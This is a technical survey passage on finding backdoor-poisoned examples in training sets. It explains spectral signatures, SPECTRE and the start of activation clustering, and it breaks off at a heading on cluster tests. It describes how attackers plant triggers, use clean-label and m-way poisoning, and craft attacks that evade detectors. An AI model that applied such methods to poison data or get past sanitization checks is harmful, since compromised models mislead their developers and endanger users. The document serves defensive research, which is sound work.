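# Detecting backdoors in training datasets: methods, adaptive attacks and use in safety standards

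## Backdoored training data and how a detector searches for it

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by an attacker. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a small number of manipulated examples to the training data, and the model then learns the backdoor during ordinary training. Developers often train on material from crowdworkers, product reviews, social media posts or customer records, and few of them could check every item. Since 2018, researchers have published methods that search a training set for the manipulated examples so that the developer can remove them.

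### A stop sign with a note on it

The standard example of a backdoor uses traffic signs. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) cut the signs out of LISA, a collection of annotated video frames from a moving car. They scaled each sign to 32 by 32 pixels and sorted the signs into five classes: restriction signs, speed limits, stop signs, warning signs and yield signs. To simulate an attack, they pasted an image like a post-it note near the bottom of some stop signs, changed the labels to "speed limit", and added these pictures to the training set. A network trained on this set still recognises a plain stop sign but classifies a stop sign with a note on it as a speed limit, which could cause a self-driving car to go through a junction without stopping.

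The method comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). *BadNets* tested it on traffic signs and found that the backdoor barely affected normal performance. A traffic-sign detector trained on clean data averaged 90.0% accuracy. A version with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square averaged 89.3% on clean images and classified 90.3% of the stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

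Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because developers measure a model's accuracy on examples held back from training, and those examples have no stickers, since only the attacker knows that stickers matter. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor did lower accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% when the trigger was a yellow square and to 76.3% when it was a sticker of a bomb. But to notice the drop, a developer would need a clean model for comparison, and a developer whose only data is poisoned does not have one.

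### Vocabulary

The *trigger* is the pattern that activates a backdoor. Here it is the note, but in a text it can be a phrase. Chen and colleagues also poisoned a film-review classifier by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. The *target class* is the label the attacker wants the model to output, which is "speed limit" in the first example and "negative" in the second. A *poisoned example* is a training example that the attacker has added or changed to create the backdoor.

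Both of these are *dirty-label* attacks, because the poisoned examples carry wrong labels. Anyone who looked through the LISA images labeled as speed limits would see that some were stop signs. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker alters pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their correct labels unchanged. One such attack overlays a faint wave pattern on the pictures. Another distorts them before adding the trigger, so that their natural features are harder to learn than the trigger.

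The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training set that is poisoned, though some authors use the term for the share of one class. The two can differ greatly. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs used in much of this research, has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports adding 250 poisoned images to one class as 5% poisoning, which is about 0.5% of the whole set.

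How much data an attacker must poison varies so much that no rate looks safe. In the LISA experiment, no backdoor took hold when 10% or less of the target class was poisoned, but most of the 5% attacks on CIFAR-10 worked. In 2017, Xinyun Chen and co-authors attacked a face-recognition system using a pair of black-framed glasses as the trigger. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021), that attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with roughly one poisoned example in ten thousand.

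### Who controls what

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker and defender can do, is that the attacker controls some of the training examples and the defender trains the model. Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, but that a separate user trains the network on data from an outside source. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker controls at most half of the dataset and also knows which defences the defender may use. This last assumption makes a large difference to the results, as attacks designed to evade particular detectors show.

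The defender has the whole dataset and can train on it as often as they like, but does not know the trigger. In *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the defender also does not know whether anyone has tampered with the data.

The attacker may also do the training. Gu and colleagues considered this case, in which a customer hands the training to a cloud provider or downloads a ready-made network. The attacker can then change the training procedure or set the network's weights by hand. Guo and colleagues call this full control, and point out that checking the training set can work as a defence only when the attacker has partial control. A customer who receives a finished model from a dishonest trainer has no dataset to search, or only one that the trainer chose to hand over. *RPP* (2026), which covers only poisoned data, describes full control as a strong but less practical assumption.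 That seems to dismiss it too quickly, since many developers build on networks they have downloaded.

Searching a dataset is one of several defences that the literature calls "detection". Some methods inspect a finished model. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), for example, assumes a defender who has no data and queries the last part of the network to determine whether the model has a backdoor and which class it targets. Other methods filter inputs while the model is in use. *ODPure* (2026) protects systems that locate objects in images, and its defender sees only the current input and the model's output. The same division exists for language models, where *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) treats the developer who trains on collected data separately from the recipient of a trained model. A good score on one of these tasks is no evidence of a good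 score on another. For example, a method that inspects models may correctly report a backdoor without showing the developer which of 50,000 training images to delete.

### The pipeline

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses the term "dataset sanitization" for inspecting training examples and filtering out or repairing the anomalous ones. Most detectors follow the same steps.

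1. The defender trains a network on the suspect data in the usual way, with no protection. If the data contains poison, the network will probably learn the backdoor. The method depends on this, because it looks for the traces that the backdoor leaves.
2. The defender runs every training example through the network and records its *representation*, the vector of numbers that a late layer computes for it. The final layer turns this vector into a probability for each class.
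3. Within each label, the defender scores the representations by how unusual they are, or sorts them into groups.
4. The defender removes the examples with suspicious scores, or the whole of a suspicious group.
5. The defender trains a new network from scratch on what remains.

The third step examines each label separately because poisoned examples carry the label the attacker gave them. In the LISA set, the speed-limit class contains two groups of images, real speed-limit signs and stop signs with notes on them, while an untouched class contains only one group. The detector has to determine whether a class contains two groups and, if so, which one is poisoned.

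The detector uses representations because raw pixels vary too much from picture to picture. Chen and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned. Grouping the raw images separated poisoned from clean data with 58.6% accuracy, while grouping the representations did so with 99.97%. Their explanation is that the network can reach the same answer from different features. It classifies a real speed-limit sign by the features of such signs, but classifies the doctored stop sign as a speed limit because it detects the features of a stop sign together with a note. The representations in the late layers therefore still differ, even though the final answer is the same.

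*Latent separability* is the assumption that poisoned and clean examples of one class form distinguishable groups in the representation. Qi and colleagues call the pipeline a "post-hoc workflow" and object that the defender first lets the attack proceed, then hopes that the resulting network keeps the two groups apart. The separation can be faint when the poisoning rate is low, and an attacker can try to suppress it. They propose changing how the network is trained in the pipeline's first step.

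The pipeline produces a cleaned dataset that can be used to train any later model, a practical advantage over defences that build protection into the training of the final model. Qi and colleagues note that a developer could clean the data with a small network and then train a large one of a different design. The last step can also be shortened. Chen and colleagues relabelled the suspect examples with their original classes and continued training the old network on them. On MNIST this took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset when training from scratch.

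### Four measurements

Write P for the set of poisoned examples, C for the clean ones and S for the examples that the detector flags. Two measurements describe the search itself:

- The *detection rate* is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, |S ∩ P| / |P|.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean examples that it flags, |S ∩ C| / |C|.

The other two describe the model that comes out of the last step:

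- The *attack success rate* after retraining is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the new model assigns to the target class. Testers leave out inputs that belong to the target class anyway.
- *Clean accuracy* is the new model's ordinary accuracy on test inputs without the trigger.

Computing the detection rate requires knowing which examples are poisoned. Researchers know this because they poisoned the data themselves. A company that runs a detector on data from the internet gets a list of suspected examples but cannot tell what share of the poisoned examples the list includes.

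The detection rate is the share of poisoned images that a detector flags, but whether a backdoor survives depends on how many poisoned images remain and how easily the network learns that particular trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training set holds 50,000 images and an attacker has poisoned 500 of them. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% flags 475 poisoned images and 990 clean ones. About two thirds of the images the developer removes are clean, and 25 poisoned images remain. If the network can learn this trigger from only 20 images, the retrained model has a working backdoor. If the attacker had instead poisoned only 60 images and the detector had flagged just 75% of them, 15 would remain and the attack would fail despite the lower detection rate.

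In real experiments, too, the detection rate only loosely predicts whether a backdoor survives. In one run by Tran and colleagues, the detector missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, a detection rate of 77%, yet the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained without poison. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) reports the opposite case, in which the backdoor can survive. Retraining without the suspected images brought the attack success rate below 0.52% for most attacks, but it could stay high for two of them on some datasets. One of these attacks warps each image slightly, and the other blends a pattern into it.

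The attack success rate needs a baseline too, because a clean network makes mistakes. For one attack by Tran and colleagues with "cat" as the target class, a network trained on clean data classified 8.0% of the triggered images as cats. The cleaned-up network's rate of 8.3% is therefore no sign that the backdoor survived.

To check whether deleting data weakens a backdoor regardless of which examples are removed, Yang and colleagues removed randomly chosen images, taking as many from each class as their detector had flagged. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate after retraining was 93.56% with random removal and 0.54% when they removed the flagged images. Clean accuracy was 94.58% with random removal and 94.61% with the detector, both close to the 94.97% from training on the original unpoisoned data, so clean accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two methods.

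### What the defender must know beforehand

Published detection rates often depend on information that a real defender may lack, most commonly the amount of poison. Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples to decide how many examples to remove. If the bound is too low, some poison stays in the data, and a generous bound removes clean examples as well.

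A detector may also be given the target class. When Yang and colleagues compared their detector with eight others, they gave one of them, SPECTRE, both the target class and the exact number of poisoned examples, which they call a semi-oracle setting. The result shows what SPECTRE can do under favourable conditions, and probably overstates how well it would work for a developer with an unfamiliar dataset. Many other detectors estimate the target class and search only there, which avoids false positives in the other classes but finds no poisoned examples if the estimate is wrong.

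The third is a *trusted set*, a small collection of examples that the defender has verified as clean. Activation clustering needs none. Chen and colleagues presented this as its main advantage over earlier defences, some of which required 10,000 or more trusted images. Later detectors use a trusted set again, but a smaller one. Qi and colleagues work with 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues with 30 per class. The latter method gets worse with much smaller sets, because a few images cannot cover the normal variety within a class. At 30 per class, a dataset with a hundred classes needs 3,000 verified images.

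A defender can take and label such pictures in-house or get them from a source they trust. Qi and colleagues also mention sifting a small clean set out of the suspect data. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* tests one tool for this, Meta-Sift, which picked clean examples accurately when it had to select a small fraction of the dataset but did worse when it had to select 80% or more.

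## Scoring examples by unusual variance: spectral signatures and SPECTRE

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE detect poisoned examples without a trusted set. Both use the effect that a small group of unusual examples has on the variance of its class's representations. If the poisoned examples all differ from the clean ones in the same way, they increase the variance along one direction. Tran and colleagues called this effect a spectral signature because it appears in the spectrum of the representations, the list of numbers that measure how much they vary along each of their main directions. A defender who finds the direction with increased variance can rank the examples by how far out they lie along it.

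### The spectral-signature algorithm

The defender first picks a late layer of the network to supply the representations and sets a number B, an upper bound on how many poisoned examples the dataset contains. The steps are then:

1. Train the network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take one class with n examples. Record the representation rᵢ of each example and compute their average, r̄.
3. Subtract r̄ from every representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
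4. Compute v, the top right singular vector of M. This is the direction, written as a vector of length one, along which the centred representations vary most.
5. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², its squared projection on v.
6. Remove the 1.5 × B examples with the highest scores.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other class, then train a new network from random starting weights on the examples that remain.

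Later papers often call the method the "PCA defence", after principal component analysis, because v is the first principal component. The defender does not know on which side of the average the poison lies, so the method squares the projection to give high scores to examples far from it in either direction. The factor of 1.5 leaves a margin for clean examples that score higher than poisoned ones.

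### Why raw pixels are not enough

The same calculation can be run on raw pixels, but they vary too much from picture to picture for this method to work, as they do for clustering. One of Tran and colleagues' triggers changed a single pixel out of 1,024 in pictures of cars labelled as cats. When they plotted 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones along the direction of greatest pixel variance, the two groups did not separate enough for detection. Training usually flips and shifts images at random, which moves the trigger, but the signal was still too weak when they left out these changes.

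The two groups did separate in the representations. Tran and colleagues suggest that this happens because the trigger alone is enough to predict the target label, so training amplifies whatever signal the trigger produces. They also tried simpler scores on the same representations. Scoring by vector length left a large overlap between the groups, and projecting onto a random direction did not help. The method therefore needs both a trained network and the particular direction v.

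### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues support the algorithm with a lemma about two distributions. Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class, with mean μ_D, and W the distribution of poisoned ones, with mean μ_W. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of D and of W in every direction, so that σ is at least the standard deviation along the noisiest direction. The lemma requires

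‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

If this holds, then for some cut-off distance from the class average along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond the cut-off and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie within it.

The proof compares variances. Write Δ for the difference between the two means. The covariance matrix of the mixed class, which gives its variance in every direction, is

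Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The spread within the two groups contributes at most σ² in any direction. The gap between the groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line that joins the means and nothing at right angles to it. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v must be at least as large as the variance along that line, and this is possible only if v points largely the same way. Rearranging gives

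(v · Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

Under the lemma's condition, the right-hand side is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², so it is at least 4σ²/ε. Tran and colleagues print 2σ²/ε here, but their steps give the larger figure, and the rest of the proof depends on it. The two means therefore lie at least 2σ/√ε apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of any distribution with variance σ² lies more than σ/√ε from its mean. A cut-off about halfway between the means then separates most of the clean examples from most of the poisoned ones.

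Taking square roots gives a minimum distance of σ√(6/ε), which is about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24.5σ when 1% is poisoned. Rare poison is harder to find because each poisoned example adds only a small amount to the variance along Δ. With fewer of them, each must lie further out for the total to exceed the class's natural spread.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality covers distributions with very long tails, and a much smaller gap is enough for bell-shaped ones. Tran and colleagues describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary. They also prove a version for finite samples, which raises the constant to 10 and requires on the order of d log n/ε examples, where d is the number of entries in the representation. Later CIFAR-10 experiments used representations with 4,096 entries. At ε = 5%, d/ε alone is about 82,000, while a CIFAR-10 class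 has 5,000 clean images. Unless the hidden constant is very small, the theorem does not cover these experiments, and the evidence for the method is its measured results.

Even where the lemma applies, it does not guarantee complete removal. In a class with 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images, it allows about 240 clean images to lie beyond the cut-off.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet, a standard type of image-recognition network, and took the representations from its second-to-last residual unit. They chose eight pairs of source and target classes, such as airplanes labelled as birds, and used a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. Their full results cover 18 attacks, each tested with both 250 and 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000.

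The poison visibly changed the spectrum. Adding poisoned airplanes to the bird class raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second only from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the top value from 1,017 to 1,884.

The method removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs. With 500 poisoned images, it never left more than seven. With 250, it left at most 57, and retraining still removed the backdoor in that run. Across all 36 runs, the attack success rate after retraining was at most 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. Clean accuracy after retraining was between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for the clean network.

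In all six runs that left more than five poisoned images, the original attack had succeeded less than 90% of the time. This fits the explanation that training amplifies the trigger, since a network that has only partly learned the backdoor would give the detector a weaker signal. This matters if a partly learned backdoor is still useful to an attacker. In the run that left 57 poisoned images, the original attack had succeeded 74% of the time, which would be enough for many purposes.

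A class that mixes several kinds of image has a larger natural variance, which could hide the poison. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets" and poisoned it with cars labelled as pets. The method removed all the poisoned images in all eight runs. When they instead labelled pets as cars, between zero and six poisoned images remained, and attack success after retraining was at most 0.25%. With a different network design, VGG, the method left between zero and 23 of 500 poisoned images.

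Tran and colleagues reported results for the second-to-last residual unit because, on average, it removed the most poisoned images. A defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned cannot choose a layer this way. The choice may not have mattered much, though, since they say that many of the later layers worked. Other researchers have since applied the method to source code, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) examines how to tune it.

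### A case that the top direction misses

The method's weakness is that the direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the poison. Suppose each example is represented by two numbers, and a class contains 4,900 clean and 100 poisoned examples, so ε is 2%. The clean examples have variance 9 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The poisoned examples have the same variances, but their mean is 6 units from the clean mean on the second axis.

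Anyone who plotted the second axis would see the poison at once, because it lies six standard deviations from the clean average. But from the covariance formula, the variance of the whole class on that axis is only

1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 6² ≈ 1.7.

The variance on the first axis is still 9, so v points along that axis, where the poisoned examples look exactly like the clean ones. A defender who knew exactly how many examples were poisoned would remove the 150 highest-scoring examples, and on average only three of those would be poisoned.

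The top direction would switch to the second axis only if the 100 poisoned examples were more than 20 units away instead of 6, or if poison at a distance of 6 made up more than a third of the class. The lemma requires an even larger distance of √(6 × 9/0.02), or about 52, because its σ² must cover the noisiest direction, where the variance is 9.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (ICML 2021) found that real representations behave like this quite often. The direction separating poisoned from clean images commonly had low variance, and the PCA defence failed under most of the attacks they tried. An attacker can also weaken the signal on purpose. In the "m-way" attacks they tested, the attacker uses m different marks, such as three coloured pixels in different places, and puts only one in each poisoned training image. The poisoned images then form several smaller groups with different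 signatures. At test time the attacker uses all m marks together, which strengthens the trigger.

### How SPECTRE rescales the data

In the example, the defender could find the poison by measuring each axis in units of the clean examples' standard deviation. The difficulty is that the defender does not know which examples are clean. SPECTRE, short for "Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation", estimates the clean mean and covariance from the contaminated class and then rescales the class accordingly. For a class with n clean examples, it works in five steps:

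1. Centre the representations and project them onto their top k singular directions, so that each example has k numbers instead of 4,096.
2. Compute robust estimates μ̂ and Σ̂ of the clean mean and covariance.
3. Whiten the data: replace each projected representation h by h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂). If the estimates are good, the clean examples then have variance 1 in every direction.
4. Give each example a quantum entropy score, which measures how far it lies from the centre and gives more weight to directions with excess variance.
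5. Remove the 1.5εn examples with the highest scores, where εn is the assumed number of poisoned examples.

Hayase and colleagues define ε as the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean images in the target class, so ε = 10% means 500 poisoned images for 5,000 clean ones.

A robust estimate changes little when a small number of data points are corrupted. The estimator in step 2, from earlier work by Diakonikolas and co-authors, assumes that clean data follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve. It first pairs up the examples, subtracts one member of each pair from the other and divides the result by √2, which gives data with an average of zero and the original covariance. For Gaussian data, the covariance determines the variance of any quadratic function of the data. The algorithm searches for the quadratic function whose variance most exceeds the predicted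 value. If the excess is large, it drops the points with the most extreme values and recalculates. When no large excess remains, it accepts the covariance. After rescaling the data, it estimates the mean in a similar way, repeatedly finding a direction with too much variance and dropping the points furthest out along it.

The theory behind this estimator requires a number of examples that grows with d²/ε². Ignoring constants, that is several billion for 4,096 dimensions and ε = 5%. Projecting to k = 20 dimensions still leaves a requirement of 160,000, so the formal guarantee again does not clearly extend to a class of 5,000 images. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, later proved that, in a simplified setting, a defence built around SPECTRE prevents the model from learning a backdoor. They describe the proof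 as the first theoretical justification for defences that use robust covariance estimates.

The estimates need to be robust. If the defender whitened the data with the ordinary covariance of the whole class, including the poison, every direction would have variance 1, and the excess variance caused by the poison would disappear.

### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, the defender could score examples along the top direction, as the spectral-signature method does, or by their squared distance from the centre. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, explain why each can fail. If the outliers form several groups in different directions, a score along one direction misses the groups that lie in other directions. If a group of outliers shares a modest shift in one direction, each outlier's total distance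 may look ordinary, because random variation in all the other directions outweighs the shift.

Their score is a compromise between the two. In the form that Hayase and colleagues use, it is

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1)).

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, including the poisoned ones, and ‖Σ̃‖₂ is the largest variance in any direction. Σ̃ would equal the identity matrix, I, if the class were clean and the estimates exact. The matrix exponential, exp, keeps the main directions of Σ̃ and gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its excess variance. Dividing by Tr(Q), the sum of these weights, makes the weights add up to one, so the score is a weighted average of an example's squared distances along these directions.

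The number α sets how strongly the weights favour the top direction. At α = 0 all directions count equally, and the score is the squared distance from the centre divided by k. As α grows towards infinity, the weight concentrates on the top direction. Dong and colleagues derive the weights by maximising α times the weighted variance plus an entropy term, which is larger when the weight is spread over many directions. The method takes its name from this entropy, which physicists use for quantum states, but it involves no quantum computing. Dong and colleagues found that the score did particularly well when the normal data varied about equally in all directions or could be whitened to do so.

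The two-axis example can now be finished. Suppose the robust estimates are exactly right. Whitening divides the first axis by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, so the clean examples have variance 1 on both. The whole class has variance 1 on the first axis and about 1.7 on the second, which is now the top direction. The exponent in Q is 0 for the first axis and α for the second. With α = 4, the weights are 1 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6, and the score of a point (x, y) is

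τ = (x² + 54.6y²)/55.6.

A clean point one standard deviation out on both axes scores 1. A poisoned point in the middle of its group, at (0, 6), scores about 35. A clean point 9 units out on the original first axis had a spectral score of 81, far above the scores of most poisoned points. After whitening, it lies at (3, 0) and scores 0.16. If the data are bell-shaped, removing the 150 highest-scoring examples now eliminates essentially all 100 poisoned ones and about 50 clean ones. The lemma would still not guarantee this, since it requires a distance of 17.3 at σ = 1 and ε = 2%.

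Hayase and colleagues set α to 4 in all their experiments. In a test with one pixel as the trigger and 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction left 118 of them in the data, squared distance left three, and α = 4 left none. The top direction failed despite the large amount of poison because the poisoned images varied among themselves in many directions, and the top direction pointed 36° away from the line between the two averages. With three pixels and only 62 poisoned images, squared distance did worst, leaving 22, while the top direction and α = 4 each left five.

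### Choosing the dimension and the target class

The defender still has to choose k. If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poison. If k is too large, the projection includes directions in which the clean data are far from Gaussian, which makes the robust estimates inaccurate. No single value suited every attack. k had to be at most about 55 for one clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images, but at least about 85 for a two-pixel attack with 31 poisoned images.

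Hayase and colleagues choose k by trying many values. For each one, they run SPECTRE, remove the suspected examples, compute the covariance of those that remain, whiten the whole class with this covariance and calculate the average quantum entropy score. They keep the k with the highest average. When SPECTRE removes the right examples, the covariance accurately describes the clean data, so the poisoned examples get high scores. Any poison it misses contributes to the covariance, which lowers the poison's scores.

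This automatic choice of k worked almost as well as picking the best k for each experiment in hindsight. Across the attacks, it removed 98.2% of the poisoned images on average and 87.1% in the worst case, compared with 98.6% and 90.3% for the best k. A fixed k of 20 removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case, while a fixed k of 100 removed 86.8% on average and 4.0% in the worst case.

To identify the target class, the defender runs the search for k on every class and picks the one with the highest average score. This method picked the right class every time in the experiments where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time.

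### What SPECTRE achieved

Hayase and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and the same type of network as Tran and colleagues. In most experiments they added images of trucks labelled as deer, with either coloured pixels or faint waves as the trigger. The table gives some of their results. Each detector removed 1.5 times as many images from the target class as had been poisoned.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Attack success afterwards | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
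|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 0 | 34.8% | 122 | 0.0% |
| One wave | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 97.6% | 493 | 0.4% |
| Two waves | 125 | 88.1% | 0 | 86.8% | 124 | 0.0% |

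Spectral signatures did much worse here than in the original experiments. With a one-pixel trigger and 250 poisoned images, they removed 103 of the images, compared with 193 in Tran and colleagues' worst run with that number. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of classes and triggers. When Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images on nine other pairs of classes, spectral signatures removed between 195 and 491 of them, while SPECTRE removed at least 493 every time. The early results for spectral signatures therefore look somewhat lucky, or at least do not carry over to every pair of classes.

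In the one-pixel run with 125 poisoned images, attack success rose from 62.7% to 83.4% after filtering with spectral signatures. The filter removed only clean images, which increased the poisoned share of the class. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the increase may be chance.

The hardest cases for spectral signatures were attacks with enough poison to create a backdoor but too little to dominate the variance. For the one-pixel attack, Hayase and colleagues put this range at roughly 64 to 256 poisoned images. SPECTRE also removed none of the poisoned images in any of these attacks when there were only 15, but the attacks did not work with so few.

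The results were similar for clean-label attacks. One attack that distorted 62 pictures of deer and added a patch to their corners succeeded 85.6% of the time. SPECTRE removed all 62 pictures, while spectral signatures removed none. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in the other clean-label attacks that succeeded more than 10% of the time. Hayase and colleagues counted the removed images in these experiments but did not retrain the network, although retraining could hardly have produced a backdoor with no poisoned images left.

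The SPECTRE paper also tests how much whitening contributes to the method's results. In the three-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed none of them without whitening, 119 when whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 245 when whitening with a robust estimate of the covariance. The difference was largest for weak signals. Against a clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images, all three versions removed all 500.

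Hayase and colleagues claim in their abstract that SPECTRE achieves complete removal whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, but their appendix contains exceptions. In an attack using three pixels and 125 dogs labelled as cats, SPECTRE removed only one poisoned image, and the attack succeeded 66.8% of the time after retraining, compared with 53.3% without a defence. In another, using 500 airplanes labelled as trucks, it removed 374 poisoned images, but attack success fell only from 99.5% to 57.6%. They suspect that for some pairs of classes the network merges clean and poisoned images before the layer that SPECTRE examines. If so, no rescaling at that layer can separate them, and the defender would have to examine an earlier layer.

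SPECTRE also failed in later tests. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), its accuracy on the image dataset STL10 never exceeded 50%, and attacks designed to evade such detectors can hide the poison from it completely. Wang and colleagues tested SPECTRE and other defences in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model on their own private data. With 3% of the participants malicious, every existing defence removed much of the poison in each round but missed a little. After thousands of rounds, attack success approached 100% under all of them, though SPECTRE delayed this the longest. A developer who cleans a fixed dataset and trains once faces less risk, but the result is a reason to be wary of continued training on filtered data.

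### Assumptions about the amount of poison

Like spectral signatures, SPECTRE needs an estimate of how much poison there is, and an estimate that is too low can leave enough poison for the attack to succeed. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images and the defender assumes 100, the defender removes 150 images and at least 350 poisoned ones remain. In the one-pixel attack, 125 poisoned images were enough for a 62.7% success rate.

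Overestimating ε is less dangerous for SPECTRE. In three pixel attacks, Hayase and colleagues varied the number of images they removed. Once they removed at least as many images as the attacker had added, removing more made little difference to the share of poison they caught. This tested only the final cut-off. SPECTRE also uses the estimate of ε in the robust estimation and to choose k and the target class, and a large error there could have other effects.

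Both methods also assume that the poisoned examples are a minority of their class. Spectral signatures measure distance from the average of the whole class. If the centres of the clean and poisoned groups lie a distance g apart along v, they are εg and (1 − ε)g from that average, respectively. At ε = 50% these distances are equal, so a squared projection cannot distinguish the groups.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) reports this problem on CIFAR-10 with a small square as the trigger. It measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC of spectral signatures was 0.934 when the attacker poisoned 1% of the whole dataset, 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%. At 10%, the target class held 5,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images, and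 the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time.

Part of this decline occurs because Tamang replaced each image's score with its percentile rank within its class before pooling the classes. If a third of a class is poisoned, even a perfect detector must give some poisoned images ranks as low as 67%, below many clean images from other classes. With CIFAR-10's class sizes, such a detector would reach only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78 at the three poisoning rates. The results at 1% and 5% are close to these limits, so spectral signatures still worked well there. The ranking does not account for the collapse at 10%, so defenders cannot assume that heavy poisoning is easy to detect.

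Both methods remove examples even from a clean dataset, because they always remove a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. With a bound of 500, spectral signatures discard 750 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, which is 7,500 images or 15% of the data. SPECTRE discards only 750 images, all from the one class it selects, or 1.5% of the data. But if an attacker has planted backdoors with two different target classes, a single run of SPECTRE leaves one of them untouched.

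Neither original paper includes a run on an unpoisoned dataset. Filtering such a dataset might reduce accuracy only slightly, since Tran and colleagues' networks performed about as well after filtering as before. The larger problem is that the removal of examples is no evidence of an attack, because the defender removes the same number whether or not anyone has tampered with the data. SPECTRE's average quantum entropy score could in principle help, because it was clearly higher for the target class than for the others. But Hayase and colleagues use it only to pick the most suspicious class, and they set no threshold below which a defender should conclude that the data is unpoisoned.

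## Splitting each class into clusters: activation clustering and SCAn

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE remove a fixed number of examples, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues published activation clustering in the same year as spectral signatures. Their method instead divides each class into two groups and tests whether one of them is poisoned. If neither group looks poisoned, the defender keeps the whole class. SCAn, a later method, takes the same approach but uses a trusted set to measure how much the images in a class normally vary.

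### How activation clustering works

1. Train the network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training example through it and record the output of the last hidden layer as one long vector.
3. Take the examples of one class and reduce each vector to ten numbers by independent component analysis.
4. Divide the class into two clusters with k-means.
5. Test whether either cluster is poisoned, then repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next class.

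Chen and colleagues found that detection on MNIST worked better with the last hidden layer alone than with earlier layers included. Earlier layers respond to simple image features, which probably add noise.

Independent component analysis finds directions along which the data vary independently, whereas principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance. The number of dimensions must be reduced because k-means relies on distances, which become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Results were about the same with six, ten and fourteen components.

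K-means starts with two provisional centres and assigns each example to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. It always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so finding two clusters is not evidence of poison. The method therefore depends on the test in step 5.

### Three ways to test a cluster

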